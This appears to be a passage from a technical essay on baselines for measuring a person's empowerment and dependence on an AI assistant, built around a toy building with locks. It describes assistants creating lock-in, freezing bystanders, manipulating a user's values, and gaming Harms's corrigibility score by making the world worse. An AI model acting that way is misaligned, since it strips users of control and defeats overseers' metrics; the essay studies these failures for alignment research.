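Her options a minute after the assistant disappears may be quite different from her options a month later. Suppose a locksmith can restore access to her original four rooms but takes three days to come. With a one-day horizon, r after lock-in is 0 bits. With a one-week horizon, r is 2 bits, and lock-in ties with idling. The right horizon depends on how urgently she needs the rooms, since a three-day wait is a nuisance if they are meeting rooms but an emergency if one of them holds her medicine.

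Relative reachability avoids the need for a single cut-off by giving a state less weight the longer someone would take to reach it. With a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, a room that she can reach only after 72 hours counts for about 0.49, while a room down the corridor counts for nearly 1. Lock-in therefore incurs about half the penalty of losing access to the rooms permanently. Without a discount, the penalty covers only permanent losses.

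The calculation also needs an assumption about how her behaviour changes. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* holds the user's and bystander's behaviour fixed when comparing assistants, but acknowledges that real people may adapt. Fixed behaviour would give strange results for r. Suppose she has got used to asking the assistant to open every door, including those she has keys for. If she only keeps asking after the assistant has disappeared, her effective empowerment is 0 bits, even though she could open some of the doors herself.

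Channel capacity errs in the opposite direction, because it assumes that she immediately makes the best possible use of every action. If the private locks have keypads with six-digit codes, for example, she is physically able to type any code, so the standard definition counts the room beyond as reachable whether or not she knows the right one. Lock-in with keypads therefore doesn't lower her measured empowerment, and telling her the codes doesn't raise it. To measure skill and knowledge, the calculation has to include only actions she would know how to choose. The formal model in *Human Control* does something like this by specifying how the person behaves under each set of values, without assuming that she is rational.

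A more realistic calculation would start from what she knows how to do when the assistant disappears and let that grow at the rate people relearn things. Estimating that rate requires evidence from trials where people lose their assistants. Allowing for recovery also lets the score distinguish between better and worse forms of lock-in. She might be able to get into four rooms again by the evening if the assistant left her old locks and keys in a cupboard, but she would have to wait for the locksmith if it had thrown them away. Both cases score 0 bits immediately after removal, so an assistant scored at that point has no reason to keep the keys.

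## Holding the assistant to a default policy

Instead of removing the assistant, we can stop its conduct from counting as the person's control by leaving it in the building and computing her empowerment as though it followed a fixed rule, π₀, from now on. The score is E(s_t; π₀), where s_t is again the world as the assistant has left it. This score depends only on the state of the building and the rule, not on what the assistant actually does next. The choice of rule determines whether lock-in raises the score.

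### Freezing actions or freezing the policy

We can hold an assistant to a default by fixing either its actions or its policy. If we fix its actions, it follows a schedule, such as opening the archive at noon, whatever the person says or does. If we fix its policy, its actions can still depend on what she says or does, but only according to a set rule.

In the equation for the assisted channel, freezing the policy replaces π(a_r | s) with π₀(a_r | s) at every step. Freezing the actions replaces it with a fixed action at each step, regardless of the state s. This difference matters mainly over horizons longer than one step, since a request takes a step to have any effect.

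Suppose the assistant has been serving the person, and yesterday it opened only the archive, at noon. If we replay yesterday's actions, she can reach her own four rooms and the archive, so her empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. If we instead hold fixed its policy of opening doors on request, she can reach 16 rooms, and her empowerment is 4 bits. An assistant with fixed actions may still be useful to her, but she can't direct it because it doesn't respond to her requests.

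Statisticians have studied the same choice under the name of mediation analysis, which separates the direct effect of one thing on another from the effect that passes through something in between, the mediator. In an example from Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a drug gives some patients headaches, they take aspirin for the headache, and the aspirin changes how well the drug works. Pearl defines two direct effects of the drug. Let x be treatment, x* no treatment, and Z(x*) the amount of aspirin the patient takes when untreated:

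- controlled direct effect: Y(x, z) − Y(x*, z), with aspirin held at a chosen level z
- natural direct effect: Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*), with aspirin held at the level the patient would have taken untreated

The natural direct effect can be zero when the controlled direct effect is not. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug that works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because the patient takes no aspirin when untreated, but the controlled direct effect is not zero if aspirin is held fixed at a dose z that lets the drug work.

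For the person in the building, the treatment is what she does, the mediator is what the assistant does afterwards, and the outcome is where she ends up. In one example, a heavy door opens only if she and the assistant both push, and the assistant pushes only when she asks. The natural version holds the assistant to what it would have done if she had kept silent, so it doesn't push. She can't open the door alone, so she has 0 bits of empowerment. A controlled version might hold the assistant to pushing all day. She can then go through the door or stay where she is, which is 1 bit. Both versions cut every path from her choices through the assistant, but they hold the assistant to different behavior.

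A frozen policy corresponds to neither the controlled nor the natural direct effect, because the person's actions can still affect the outcome through the assistant, which now responds by a different rule. Pearl illustrates the use of the natural direct effect with a firm that is considering whether to conceal a decision from a competitor. The firm wants to know how the decision would turn out if the competitor didn't react to it. The matching question about an assistant is how much the person could do if it never noticed what she was doing.

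This approach can also be expressed in bits. Daniel Polani, one of the originators of empowerment, helped develop a measure of causal influence that imposes values on variables instead of merely observing them (Ay and Polani, *Information Flows in Causal Networks*). *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Schamberg, Xie and colleagues, 2019) points out that imposing the mediator turns this measure into a kind of controlled direct effect, but that the measure cannot express a natural one. The paper supplies natural measures, defined for one particular value of the cause. Empowerment concerns the whole range of things a person might do, so a natural version needs a reference action, such as keeping silent. If the assistant's behaviour towards a silent user is predictable, one can work out that behaviour first and then impose it, so Ay and Polani's measure can express the natural effect after all.

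It also matters whether the person knows that the assistant's policy has changed. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) distinguishes interventions made before agents settle on their policies, which can influence those policies, from interventions made afterwards. In one of its examples, a worker is made to go to university, but the firm's hiring system doesn't take this into account when it computes its hiring rule. If we secretly replace the assistant's policy with one that ignores her requests, the person may keep asking it to open doors all day. If she knows about the change, she will walk to the rooms she can open herself. Her effective empowerment may therefore be much lower in the secret case, though channel capacity is the same in both.

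### Four candidate defaults

The choice of default changes the scores in the building a great deal.

| | Do nothing | Act at random | Obey requests | Behave as the first version did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 2 | 2.32 | 4 | 4 |
| Serve | 2 | 2.32 | 4 | 4 |
| Teach | 3 | 3.17 | 4 | 4 |
| Lock in | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Standardize | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The do-nothing column repeats the scores for removing the assistant now, but the two baselines differ when the assistant's mere presence affects her options. A robot that has stopped in the doorway of one of her four rooms leaves her three, or 1.58 bits, while removing it would give her back the fourth. An idle robot can also help her, as the one that blocked the laser beam in Salge and Polani's simulation would by staying where it was. Removing the assistant is the right baseline for finding out whether she could manage without it, and leaving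 it idle is the right one for finding out what she could do if it broke down on the spot.

Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI driving a car on a highway, where inaction would probably cause a crash. Starting the comparison earlier doesn't necessarily help, because the AI may have taken over from a human driver when the car was already moving. If the passenger dies under the default, her score is 0 bits whether the assistant has taught her to drive or welded the controls shut. And in a penalty that compares her with the default, almost anything short of a crash counts as an improvement. A better default would be to pull over and stop, after which one could count what she can do from the roadside. Lindner and colleagues note that experts can sometimes write a safe policy of this kind, but that it takes time and isn't always feasible. They regard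 designing safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem.

For the random column, suppose that the assistant ignores her requests, opens the door of the room she is in, and opens one other door, picked at random from those that it can open and she can't. She can enter that extra room by trying doors until one opens, but she can't choose which room it will be. After lock-in she therefore controls only two outcomes, staying or going somewhere unpredictable, which amounts to 1 bit, although over time she might see all 32 rooms. The ranking is the same as for doing nothing, because neither a random assistant nor an idle one responds to her requests. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) defines a similar quantity, a standardized direct effect, in which the mediator is drawn from a fixed probability distribution.

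A random default policy is easy to program and avoids having to define "nothing" for a robot that is holding a tray. However, the person's score then depends on the list of possible actions. If half of them slam doors, the default assistant will often get in the person's way, and adding a new way to cause trouble lowers the score even if the real assistant never uses it. This would make sense if random or hostile behaviour were a risk worth guarding against, but random behaviour is a poor model of the assistant simply being absent.

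With an obedient default, lock-in is joint first again. The imaginary assistant opens any door on request, including those with private locks, so the person can reach 32 rooms, which gives 5 bits. The other three courses of action all score 4. Idling scores as well as serving because the calculation assumes the assistant will obey, though it may never do so, and teaching adds nothing, as with assisted empowerment. An obedient default therefore rewards neither helping nor teaching, and it doesn't penalize lock-in, which the baseline was supposed to prevent. It is more useful for measuring how much empowerment the person loses when the assistant disobeys. When the assistant idles, she has 2 bits, but an obedient assistant would give her 4, so she loses 2 bits through its refusals.

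For the last column, suppose the assistant first arrived with an ordinary door-opener and the ability to work half the building's locks, but without the means to work the private locks it fitted later. If we hold it to the conduct and equipment of that first version, lock-in scores 0 bits and standardizing scores 5. No other default achieves this separation. The result depends on restoring the equipment as well as the conduct. If the private locks respond to the assistant's own body and we restore only its old rule of opening doors on request, lock-in returns to 5. A developer who wants this default therefore has to roll back keys, passwords and permissions along with the policy.

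The age of the default version also matters. Suppose the default is always last month's version, and the assistant fits one private lock a month on the doors it already serves. Each new lock shuts last month's version out of one room in 16, so the score falls by about 0.09 bits. A month later, the default is a version that can work that lock, so the lock no longer lowers the score. After sixteen months, all 16 rooms depend on private locks, but the score has never dropped by more than 0.09 bits. Keeping the first version as the default permanently prevents this, but the comparison becomes stranger each year as the building fills with equipment that the first version was never used with.

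### Bystanders in Disempower-Grid

The fullest published test of a reference policy concerns people whom the assistant isn't trying to help. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* measures a bystander's loss like this:

D = J(π_ref) − J(π)

J(π) adds up the bystander's effective empowerment at every step of a run in which the assistant follows π, with later steps counting for less. The reference policy π_ref runs in the same environment, with the same user and bystander. If D is positive, the assistant has disempowered the bystander. In the experiments, the reference assistant picks its actions uniformly at random rather than staying idle, although the paper uses the term "no assistance".

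The experiments take place in Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated worlds in which a user, a bystander and an assistant share a 5×5 grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk towards goals that reappear elsewhere once reached. The researchers generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of capability. They trained some assistants to raise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither objective took the bystander into account.

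| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered, empowerment objective | Bystander disempowered, goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Also freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Within each row, both objectives use the same layouts, so the large differences in the last two rows come from what the assistants learned. The researchers suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise and freezes the bystander to remove it. The other assistant's estimate of the user's empowerment already assumes that the bystander wanders at random, so that assistant has less to gain from freezing the bystander.

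Rates like these depend on the reference policy. In one layout the bystander starts out trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moves the box because nothing the user wants lies there. The researchers describe this as disempowerment by omission. A do-nothing reference would show no loss, since it would also leave the box in place. A random assistant presumably moves the box now and then by accident, so the trained assistant's failure to move it counts as a loss. Freezing shows the opposite bias, because the random assistant has that action too, and the measured loss is probably smaller than it would be against an assistant that leaves people alone. The generator also boxes in the user on purpose, to give the assistant something to do. The percentages are good evidence that helping one person can easily reduce another's control, at least on small grids, and that the training objective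 matters, but they don't estimate how often such losses occur in offices or hospitals.

The researchers also trained the assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Of the 106 layouts in which the usual assistant disempowered the bystander, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% and did not change significantly in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly.

All of this measures bystanders' empowerment. Applied to the user, the formula would no longer detect the problem, because it computes her empowerment while the trained assistant keeps acting as it does. In the building example, using capacity for simplicity, her empowerment is 2.32 bits under the random reference and 5 bits under lock-in, so the "loss" is −2.68 bits and lock-in appears as a large gain. Using the formula to train the assistant wouldn't help either, because J(π_ref), like the never-built figure,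 doesn't depend on what the assistant learns.

The program used in the experiments computes something different from the formula. To estimate a person's empowerment, it tries each of her possible first moves, then has her and everyone else, including the assistant, move at random for the rest of a three-step horizon. An assistant's readiness to help adds nothing to this estimate, because its simulated moves don't respond to hers. In the building, she would have 1 bit after lock-in against 2.32 under the reference, a loss of 1.32 bits. Applied to the user, the program would therefore detect a loss that the written definition misses. However, it would also leave out the benefit of honest service, and with only three steps and one deliberate move, it would miss most of what a person can plan. Anyone using the measure to study dependence should therefore check whether they are using the formula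 or the program.

### Harm and the choice of default

A default can also serve to judge single actions. Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), define the harm of an action by comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened if the agent had taken a default action:

harm = the average of max( 0, U(default outcome) − U(actual outcome) )

U is how well off the person is, and the average is over what might have happened under the default, given everything that did happen. Benefit is defined the same way as harm, but with the two outcomes exchanged. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility, so the definition splits that difference into two parts that a decision-maker can weigh differently.

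In one example, a disease kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, while treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both give an 80% survival rate, but half of those killed by treatment 2 would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1 and that of treatment 1 is zero. Comparing average survival can't detect this difference. In another example, an AI manages Alice's investment, and the default is to leave it unchanged. A risk-averse AI never picks a trade that adds $10 with certainty, and may cancel the investment because it counts ordinary market swings as effects of its own actions. A harm-averse AI never lowers her expected return.

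The definition alone would not count lock-in as harm. While the assistant keeps opening doors, the person is no worse off than if it had left the locks alone, so the harm is zero and the benefit is 28 rooms. Lock-in counts as harm only if U includes what she can do unaided.

Richens and colleagues treat the default as part of the question of whether an action did harm, and they offer no general method for choosing it. If a passer-by with no duty of care doesn't treat a patient, the natural default is no treatment, so the passer-by has done no harm. If a doctor ignores guidelines that require treatment, the natural default is treatment. Similarly, an assistant that refuses to open a door for a person harms her if she hired it to open doors, but merely fails to help her if it is a neighbour's. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) uses a default level of well-being instead of a default action,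 but its verdicts also change with the default, and it concedes that "reasonable people can disagree" about the right one in a euthanasia case.

Other people's reactions also complicate the comparison. Suppose the landlord would have fitted the same private locks a day later if the assistant hadn't. She would then be locked in even if the assistant had never acted, so the assistant is excused under a never-built threshold. Richens and colleagues handle such cases by freezing the third party's actions as they actually happened, as one would freeze a mediator. The landlord fitted no locks, so we assume he still fits none when the assistant refrains. She then keeps her four rooms, and the 2 bits she lost are the assistant's doing. This seems right for locks, and for a thief who robs someone just ahead of a worse thief. But Richens and colleagues also describe someone who shoots a captive to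 spare them death by torture, and most people would want to count the torture that the shot prevented. Because the causal structure is the same in all these cases, a formula can't determine which paths to freeze, and a person has to choose.

### Comparing her values with those under a null policy

An assistant can also gain by changing what the person wants. Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to rule this out with a null policy, meaning a policy of always doing nothing. Harms was looking for a formal measure of corrigibility, the readiness of an AI to let people correct it, and proposed a score of this form:

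score(π) = [ power under π − power under π₀ ] × sim( her values under π, her values under π₀ )

Here π₀ is the null policy, and sim is 1 if the two probability distributions over her values are identical and falls towards 0 as they diverge. Power in this formula is how much better the world turns out, by her own values, when she acts on those values than when she acts on others picked at random. This differs from empowerment, which is measured in bits.

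Harms illustrates power with a queen who orders her dinner. If her servants bring what she orders 70% of the time, her power is about 31 on a scale where outcomes run from −100 to 100. With perfect servants it is about 56. If they ignore her orders and read her face to serve her favourite dish, her power is 0 because her choice no longer affects anything. Satisfaction without control therefore doesn't count as power. But the measure still counts the servants' skill as the queen's power, so good service inflates it, just as it inflates assisted empowerment. Any protection has to come from the similarity term, which protects her values but not her independence.

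Harms called the comparison of values crude from the start, since it penalizes an AI for teaching a person the history of philosophy if she might change her mind as a result. One critic added that the AI couldn't shield her from manipulation by others, even at her request. If she would have fallen for a propagandist had the AI done nothing, protecting her makes her values differ from the baseline. Harms agreed and thought the problem was worse. The AI couldn't safely let her use a fortress it had built, and in the extreme it might manipulate her itself to cause the change the propagandist would have caused. Also, if the AI did nothing, she would probably switch it off and build another, so the real AI would have a reason to copy whatever the replacement would have done to her values.

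In reply, Harms suggested making the counterfactual very short. A hypothetical quantum coin gives the AI a 1 in 10³⁰ chance each minute of freezing for that minute. The proposal compares the person's values now with what they would be if the AI had just frozen. A minute's freeze hardly matters to someone already inside a fortress, so the AI may build a fortress when the person asks for one.

The reply deals with the fortress, but it does so by making the baseline nearly insensitive to slow change. It applies the one-step pause of the stepwise inaction baseline to values instead of doors. If an AI spends a year persuading her to adopt its opinions, a one-minute freeze in the eleventh month leaves her almost as persuaded as before, and the similarity stays close to 1 throughout. A longer freeze would reveal more of the persuasion but also bring back the penalty on teaching philosophy. The length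 of the pause can't distinguish good teaching from patient manipulation, since both may take equally long.

About a year later, Harms withdrew the formalism because of a flaw in its definition of power, unrelated to the null policy. The definition subtracts one imagined outcome from another. In the first, the person acts on one set of values while holding different ones. In the second, which is subtracted, her action matches her values. A strong enough AI can increase the difference by obeying her when her action and values don't match and making the world terrible when they do. Because they usually match in real life, the AI would ruin the world. Harms still favours corrigibility as a goal, but advises discarding the formula "except to use as a cautionary tale" and being extremely careful about minus signs in front of anything meant to reflect human values.

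The dependence gap, w − r, has the same defect on a smaller scale. A score that subtracts her empowerment under a default policy also has it if the default starts from the building as the assistant has left it. The assistant can then raise the score by leaving her worse off under the default.

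## Replacing the assistant with a generic tool

Someone who loses her assistant will usually find something else that does part of the job. Tool-level empowerment, t, allows for this. It is her empowerment if a generic tool replaces the assistant now, in the world that the assistant has left behind:

t = E(s_t; τ)

Here τ stands for the tool's fixed behaviour and its equipment. The person operates the tool, so its abilities count as hers, but it has none of the assistant's private keys, passwords or knowledge of her habits.

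In the building, the tool is an ordinary door-opener. Suppose it opens four of the old locks that she can't open herself, so she can reach eight rooms with it. If she has learned how the locks work, she can adjust it to open more of them and reach 16 rooms, eight with her keys and eight with the opener. The opener works on every common lock but no private ones.

| | Assisted w | Tool-level t | Unaided r | w − t | t − r |
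|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 2 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Serve | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Teach | 3 | 4 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Lock in | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Standardize | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Lock-in and standardizing have the same w and r, so no score built only from w and r can distinguish them. Their t values differ by 5 bits. The default policy based on the assistant's first version also distinguished them, but only because that version carried an ordinary door-opener.

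The last two columns add up to the dependence gap, w − r. Her dependence on a kind of technology is t − r, which is what she would lose if she had no door-opener at all. Her dependence on this one provider is w − t. After standardizing, her dependence is entirely on the technology, like that of someone who needs glasses but can buy them from any optician, and after lock-in it is entirely on the provider. A negative w − t means that an ordinary opener would do more for her than the assistant does now.

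An assistant that maximizes t will standardize the locks, keep her files in open formats, store her records where other programs can read them, and teach her skills that work with any tool.

The assistant has no reason to open doors for the person, because it scores 3 bits whether it serves her or idles. Whatever the assistant does, t includes four of the twelve doors it opens on request, because an ordinary opener would open those too, and leaves out the other eight, because no substitute can open them.

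Minimizing w − t would be worse, because it penalizes the assistant for being uniquely useful. Suppose the assistant fits private locks only on the 16 doors that neither she, the opener nor the assistant could open before. She can now reach all 32 rooms with its help and has lost no alternative, yet w − t is 2 bits, higher than for plain service. It would be better to maximize w without letting t fall, which permits these new locks and rules out lock-in.

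### Advice for a weaker model

Researchers have written little about this baseline. The closest experiment, the programming study by Ellis and colleagues, didn't measure how much people could bring about with either the trained assistant or the plain one.

A related idea comes from a forum discussion of Max Harms's work on corrigibility. One commenter suggested comparing the user's performance with a baseline in which the AI never gave advice, or in which it advised a weak model and told that model to do the task. The commenter gave no formulas, but the two comparisons are easy to write down:

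- what the advice adds = U(user with advice) − U(user without advice)
- what the user adds = U(user with advice) − U(weak model with advice)

U measures how well the task goes. Suppose the assistant tells her that the archive key hangs behind the boiler. A weak model steering a small robot could use that information as well as she can, so she adds nothing. If the assistant instead explains how lever locks work, she might get into eight rooms where the weak model gets into only two, so she adds six. Advice therefore scores higher on the second comparison when it builds on her own understanding.

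However, this baseline replaces the person, not the assistant, so it can't show whether another provider would have served her equally well. It also subtracts the weak model's performance, so the assistant can raise the score without helping her more, by phrasing its advice so that she can follow it and the weak model can't. For instance, it could refer to things only she remembers. And if she only wants the key, the most useful answer adds nothing to the score.

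### What an alternative is worth

Sociologists and economists have long studied how alternatives reduce dependence. Emerson (1962) proposed in *Power-Dependence Relations* that A depends on B more when A cares more about goals that B controls, and less when A can easily achieve them elsewhere. B's power over A equals A's dependence on B. B has this power even without making demands, so an assistant that has fitted locks that only it can open has power over the person, however promptly it opens the doors.

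The gap w − t measures only the availability part of dependence in Emerson's sense. If she stopped caring about 28 of the rooms, she would depend less on the assistant, but her capacity in bits would not change. Emerson also includes the cost of the alternatives, which t leaves out if it is calculated by just giving her an opener.

In bargaining theory, a poor alternative may give no protection at all. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, describe two people who take turns proposing how to divide a dollar. Each prefers to get the money sooner, and anyone who has just refused an offer may walk away and take an outside option, the best deal available elsewhere. If a dollar one round later is worth δ now to both, the first to propose gets 1/(1 + δ) and the other gets δ/(1 + δ). An outside option changes this only if it is worth more than δ/(1 + δ),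 or about half a dollar when both are patient. Otherwise the threat to leave isn't credible, because whoever left would end up with less.

Suppose the assistant's service is worth $100 a month to her and costs its provider nothing to supply. If she and the provider are both patient bargainers, they would settle on a price of about $50. If an ordinary door-opener would leave her $30 a month better off than nothing would, the price stays at $50. If it would leave her $60 better off, the provider has to cut the price to $40. So raising t a little when it is far below w may not reduce the provider's power over her, though the opener would still help her if the assistant broke down.

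Economists had often assumed instead that each side first receives the value of its outside option and the two then split the rest, which would leave her $65 better off with the $30 opener. In *An Outside Option Experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) report that the strategic prediction did well in the laboratory. The theory is less settled. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea study a seller facing two buyers, one who values the goods at h and one who values them at a lower figure, l. The principle predicts a price of h/2 or l, whichever is larger, but Abreu and Manea find equilibria at every price from h/2 to h. A weak alternative can therefore be worth a lot to her, but it isn't guaranteed to be.

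Economists also distinguish outside options from inside options, which are what each side has while the dispute continues. If she refuses a price rise after the assistant has standardized the locks, she is stuck in one room until a door-opener arrives. Unaided empowerment describes her position during that wait, so t cannot replace r.

### The cost of changing over

Even a good alternative takes effort to adopt. In *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, Klemperer (2005) says that a switching cost arises whenever a customer makes an investment specific to one seller, such as learning its software, that she would have to repeat with another. Sellers who expect to lock customers in often charge little at first and a lot later, as with cheap printers and expensive ink.

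If the user would need a week to set up an ordinary opener for her building, t equals r over a one-day horizon and exceeds it only over longer ones. With an AI assistant, much of the investment is what it has learned about the user. Providers competing for customers have some reason to lower this barrier. *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026) announced tools for importing memories, preferences and chat history from other AI apps into Gemini, Google's assistant. But Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* tells users to download their chats through the export menu of the assistant they are leaving, so the company losing the customer controls part of what the new tool can do for her.

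European law contains something close to t. DATUREX's *Recital 86*, an online copy of a passage from the EU's Data Act, defines "functional equivalence" after a customer changes cloud provider as the new service giving a materially comparable result for the same input, using the data the customer can export. The duty to provide this covers only features that both services offer, so, like t, it leaves out help that no substitute can give. According to DATUREX's *Art. 30 Data Act*, the duty applies to basic infrastructure such as servers and networks, while providers of other cloud services have to supply free open interfaces. Most AI assistants look more like those other services. An open interface lets her connect a substitute but doesn't guarantee that it will work as well.

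### Someone must choose the tool

The choice of tool changes the ranking in the building. If the tool opens nothing, t equals r, and standardizing ties with lock-in for last. With the ordinary opener, standardizing ranks first. With an opener that works every old lock, every course of action except lock-in scores 5 bits, so the assistant gains nothing by standardizing or teaching.

Baseball statisticians have dealt with a similar choice. Wins above replacement, or WAR, estimates how many more games a team wins with a given player than with a replacement-level one. FanGraphs' *Unifying Replacement Level* quotes the analyst Tom Tango, who defines that level as the talent a team could get for the minimum salary or by giving up very little in a trade. Until 2013, FanGraphs assumed that a team of replacement players would win 26.5% of its games, while Baseball-Reference, the other main statistics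 website, assumed 32%. Both sites rated Jack Morris as a slightly above-average pitcher with a very long career, but FanGraphs credited him with 56.9 wins above replacement and Baseball-Reference with 39.3, mostly because their baselines differed.

The sites then agreed on a replacement-level winning percentage of 29.4%. *Adjustment to WAR Replacement Level* (2013) explains that Baseball-Reference therefore credited players with a total of 125 more wins a season, although their performance had not changed.

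Evidence supported the choice. FanGraphs had looked at 24 players whom teams had just picked up cheaply, and over two seasons they had produced almost exactly zero wins above replacement. One could set the level for assistants in the same way, by finding out what people turn to when their assistant goes down and how much they lose by switching. But such evidence supports a range of levels, and both of the old baseball figures were defensible. Small differences in the level also add up. The new level lowered Luis Aparicio's career total at FanGraphs by 14.2 wins, so a score that sums w − t over years of service could depend heavily on which tool somebody picked at the start.

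Whoever picks the generic tool may have an interest in the result. A provider accused of lock-in would prefer a capable tool, which makes w − t look small, while a provider advertising its assistant would prefer a weak one. Ellis and colleagues faced a similar choice, ran a pilot, and used the version of the plain assistant that participants tended to like, which at least made the baseline harder to beat.

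### The reference level moves

For AI assistants, a natural choice of tool is the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. No single provider can withdraw it once people have copies. These models keep improving, so t rises even if the assistant does nothing.

Open-weight models are not far behind the best proprietary models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long after the first public proprietary model an open-weight model reached the same score. The lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026, and 177 days for Amazon Ergo, the leading American one. Labs may have reached these scores sooner with private models, but the person being assisted couldn't use those anyway.

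The lag depends a good deal on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at around three months overall in October 2025, but at about seven months for reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly in September 2026. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of four months since January, similar to the difference in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For cyber skills, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag in October, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported a British government estimate of four to seven months in August. The type of test matters too. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 8 to 10 months on those with private test data and 4 to 6 months on those with public data. A tool that also has to run on her own computer may be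 up to a year behind, based on an August 2025 estimate by Epoch AI.

A lag of a few months on benchmarks suggests that losing access to the best model would not by itself harm most people much. But the lag understates their dependence on a provider, because benchmarks don't measure the work of moving their data and adapting their habits to another system.

The movement also creates a loophole in the rule against lowering t. Suppose t must stay at or above its starting level of 3 bits. A year later, better openers work twelve of the old locks that she can't open, so an ordinary opener would let her reach 16 rooms, or 4 bits. The assistant could now fit private locks on eight of those doors, return her to 3 bits and still comply. To prevent this, the rule has to compare t with what today's opener would give her in a building where the assistant had never acted, which is 4 bits. As with the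 never-built baseline, that comparison gets harder to estimate every year.

Always using the original opener as the generic tool would keep the baseline fixed, but the score would eventually be based on a device that nobody sells. It would also fail to reflect new locks that block only the newer openers.

### Who decides which substitutes exist

An assistant or its provider can sometimes make the available replacements worse, which a baseball player can't easily do. Klemperer gives the example of Gillette, which repeatedly changed the design of its razors to stop competitors from selling blades that fitted them. Similarly, if the assistant's provider owns the building's common lock pattern, it could change the pattern and reduce t from 5 bits to 0. Farrell and Klemperer (2006) conclude in *Coordination and Lock-In* that dominant firms often profit from incompatibility and that firms probably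 seek it too often. An assistant trained to increase w − t would have the same incentive to make replacements incompatible.

Substitutes can also disappear without sabotage. If everyone in the neighbourhood relies on the same assistant, the makers of ordinary door-openers may go out of business, and her t falls because of her neighbours' choices. Klemperer describes how markets tip this way when a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it, after which new competitors find it very hard to enter.

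Whether the score reflects any of this depends on how the definition specifies the tool. If it fixes the tool in advance, t stays at 5 bits after standardizing, even when she can no longer buy an opener and is shut in one room. If it uses whatever is on sale, t drops to 0, which gives the assistant a reason to keep its competitors on the market. But the assistant then also loses points for events it had no part in. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that Washington debated banning open-weight models and decided against it. An effective ban could have lowered t for millions of people overnight, regardless of what their assistants had done.

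## Assuming the assistant may become unavailable

The last of the four corrections allows for the chance that the assistant stops answering. The person's score is a weighted average of what she can do with help and what she can do alone:

score = (1 − q) · w + q · r

Here w and r are her assisted and unaided empowerment, as before, and q is the weight on a future without the assistant. When q is 0, the score is assisted empowerment, and when q is 1, it is the removed-now baseline. For values in between, the assistant gets some credit for giving her more options with its help and some for leaving her able to manage without it.

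### How the weight changes the ranking

| | Score in bits | q = 0.2 | q = 0.4 | q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Serve | 4 − 2q | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Teach | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Lock in | 5 − 5q | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Standardize | 5 − 5q | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Lock-in scores highest when q is below 1/3, serving when q is between 1/3 and 1/2, and teaching when q is above 1/2. These thresholds and the other figures for the building below are original calculations from its room counts, not published results.

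The weighted score also gives the assistant a reason to combine teaching with service, which neither w nor r does alone. If the assistant hands over the keys to eight rooms and still opens doors on request, w is 4 bits and r is 3, so the score is 4 − q. This is higher than the score for plain service or plain teaching when q is strictly between 0 and 1, and higher than the score for lock-in when q is above 1/4.

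Lock-in and standardizing get the same score for every weight q. Replacing r with tool-level empowerment t distinguishes them. The weight q then applies to a future in which she uses an ordinary door-opener, and standardizing scores 5 bits for every q.

### Turning a failure rate into a weight

The weight q can come from a forecast. Suppose the assistant has a chance δ of failing for good on each day, and each later day counts γ times as much as the day before. The chance that it still works after k days is (1 − δ)ᵏ, so the share of the total weight that falls on days with a working assistant is

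(1 − γ) · Σ γᵏ(1 − δ)ᵏ = (1 − γ) / (1 − γ + γδ)

The rest of the weight falls on days without it:

q = γδ / (1 − γ + γδ)

With γ = 0.99, q reaches 1/3 when δ is about 0.5% a day (an average assistant lifetime of about 200 days) and 1/2 when δ is about 1% (about 100 days). This discount factor gives most of the weight to roughly the next 100 days, so in the building, teaching wins if the assistant will probably fail within that period.

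Most people would expect an assistant to last longer than that. If it lasts 1,000 days on average, δ is 0.1% and q is only 0.09, so lock-in wins easily. But the result also depends on how much weight the calculation gives to the distant future. At the same failure rate, q rises to about 0.5 with γ = 0.999 and about 0.91 with γ = 0.9999, and teaching wins at the latter value. A higher γ gives more weight to the time after the assistant has gone, so it discourages dependence more.

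Repairs have the opposite effect. If a broken assistant has a chance μ of coming back each day, the weight becomes

q = γδ / (1 − γ + γδ + γμ)

With δ at 1% and repairs that take three days on average, q falls from about 0.5 to 0.03. The score then favours lock-in, although she would be shut in one room three or four times a year, for about three days each time. Those days lower an average over time only slightly, however urgently she needs the other rooms.

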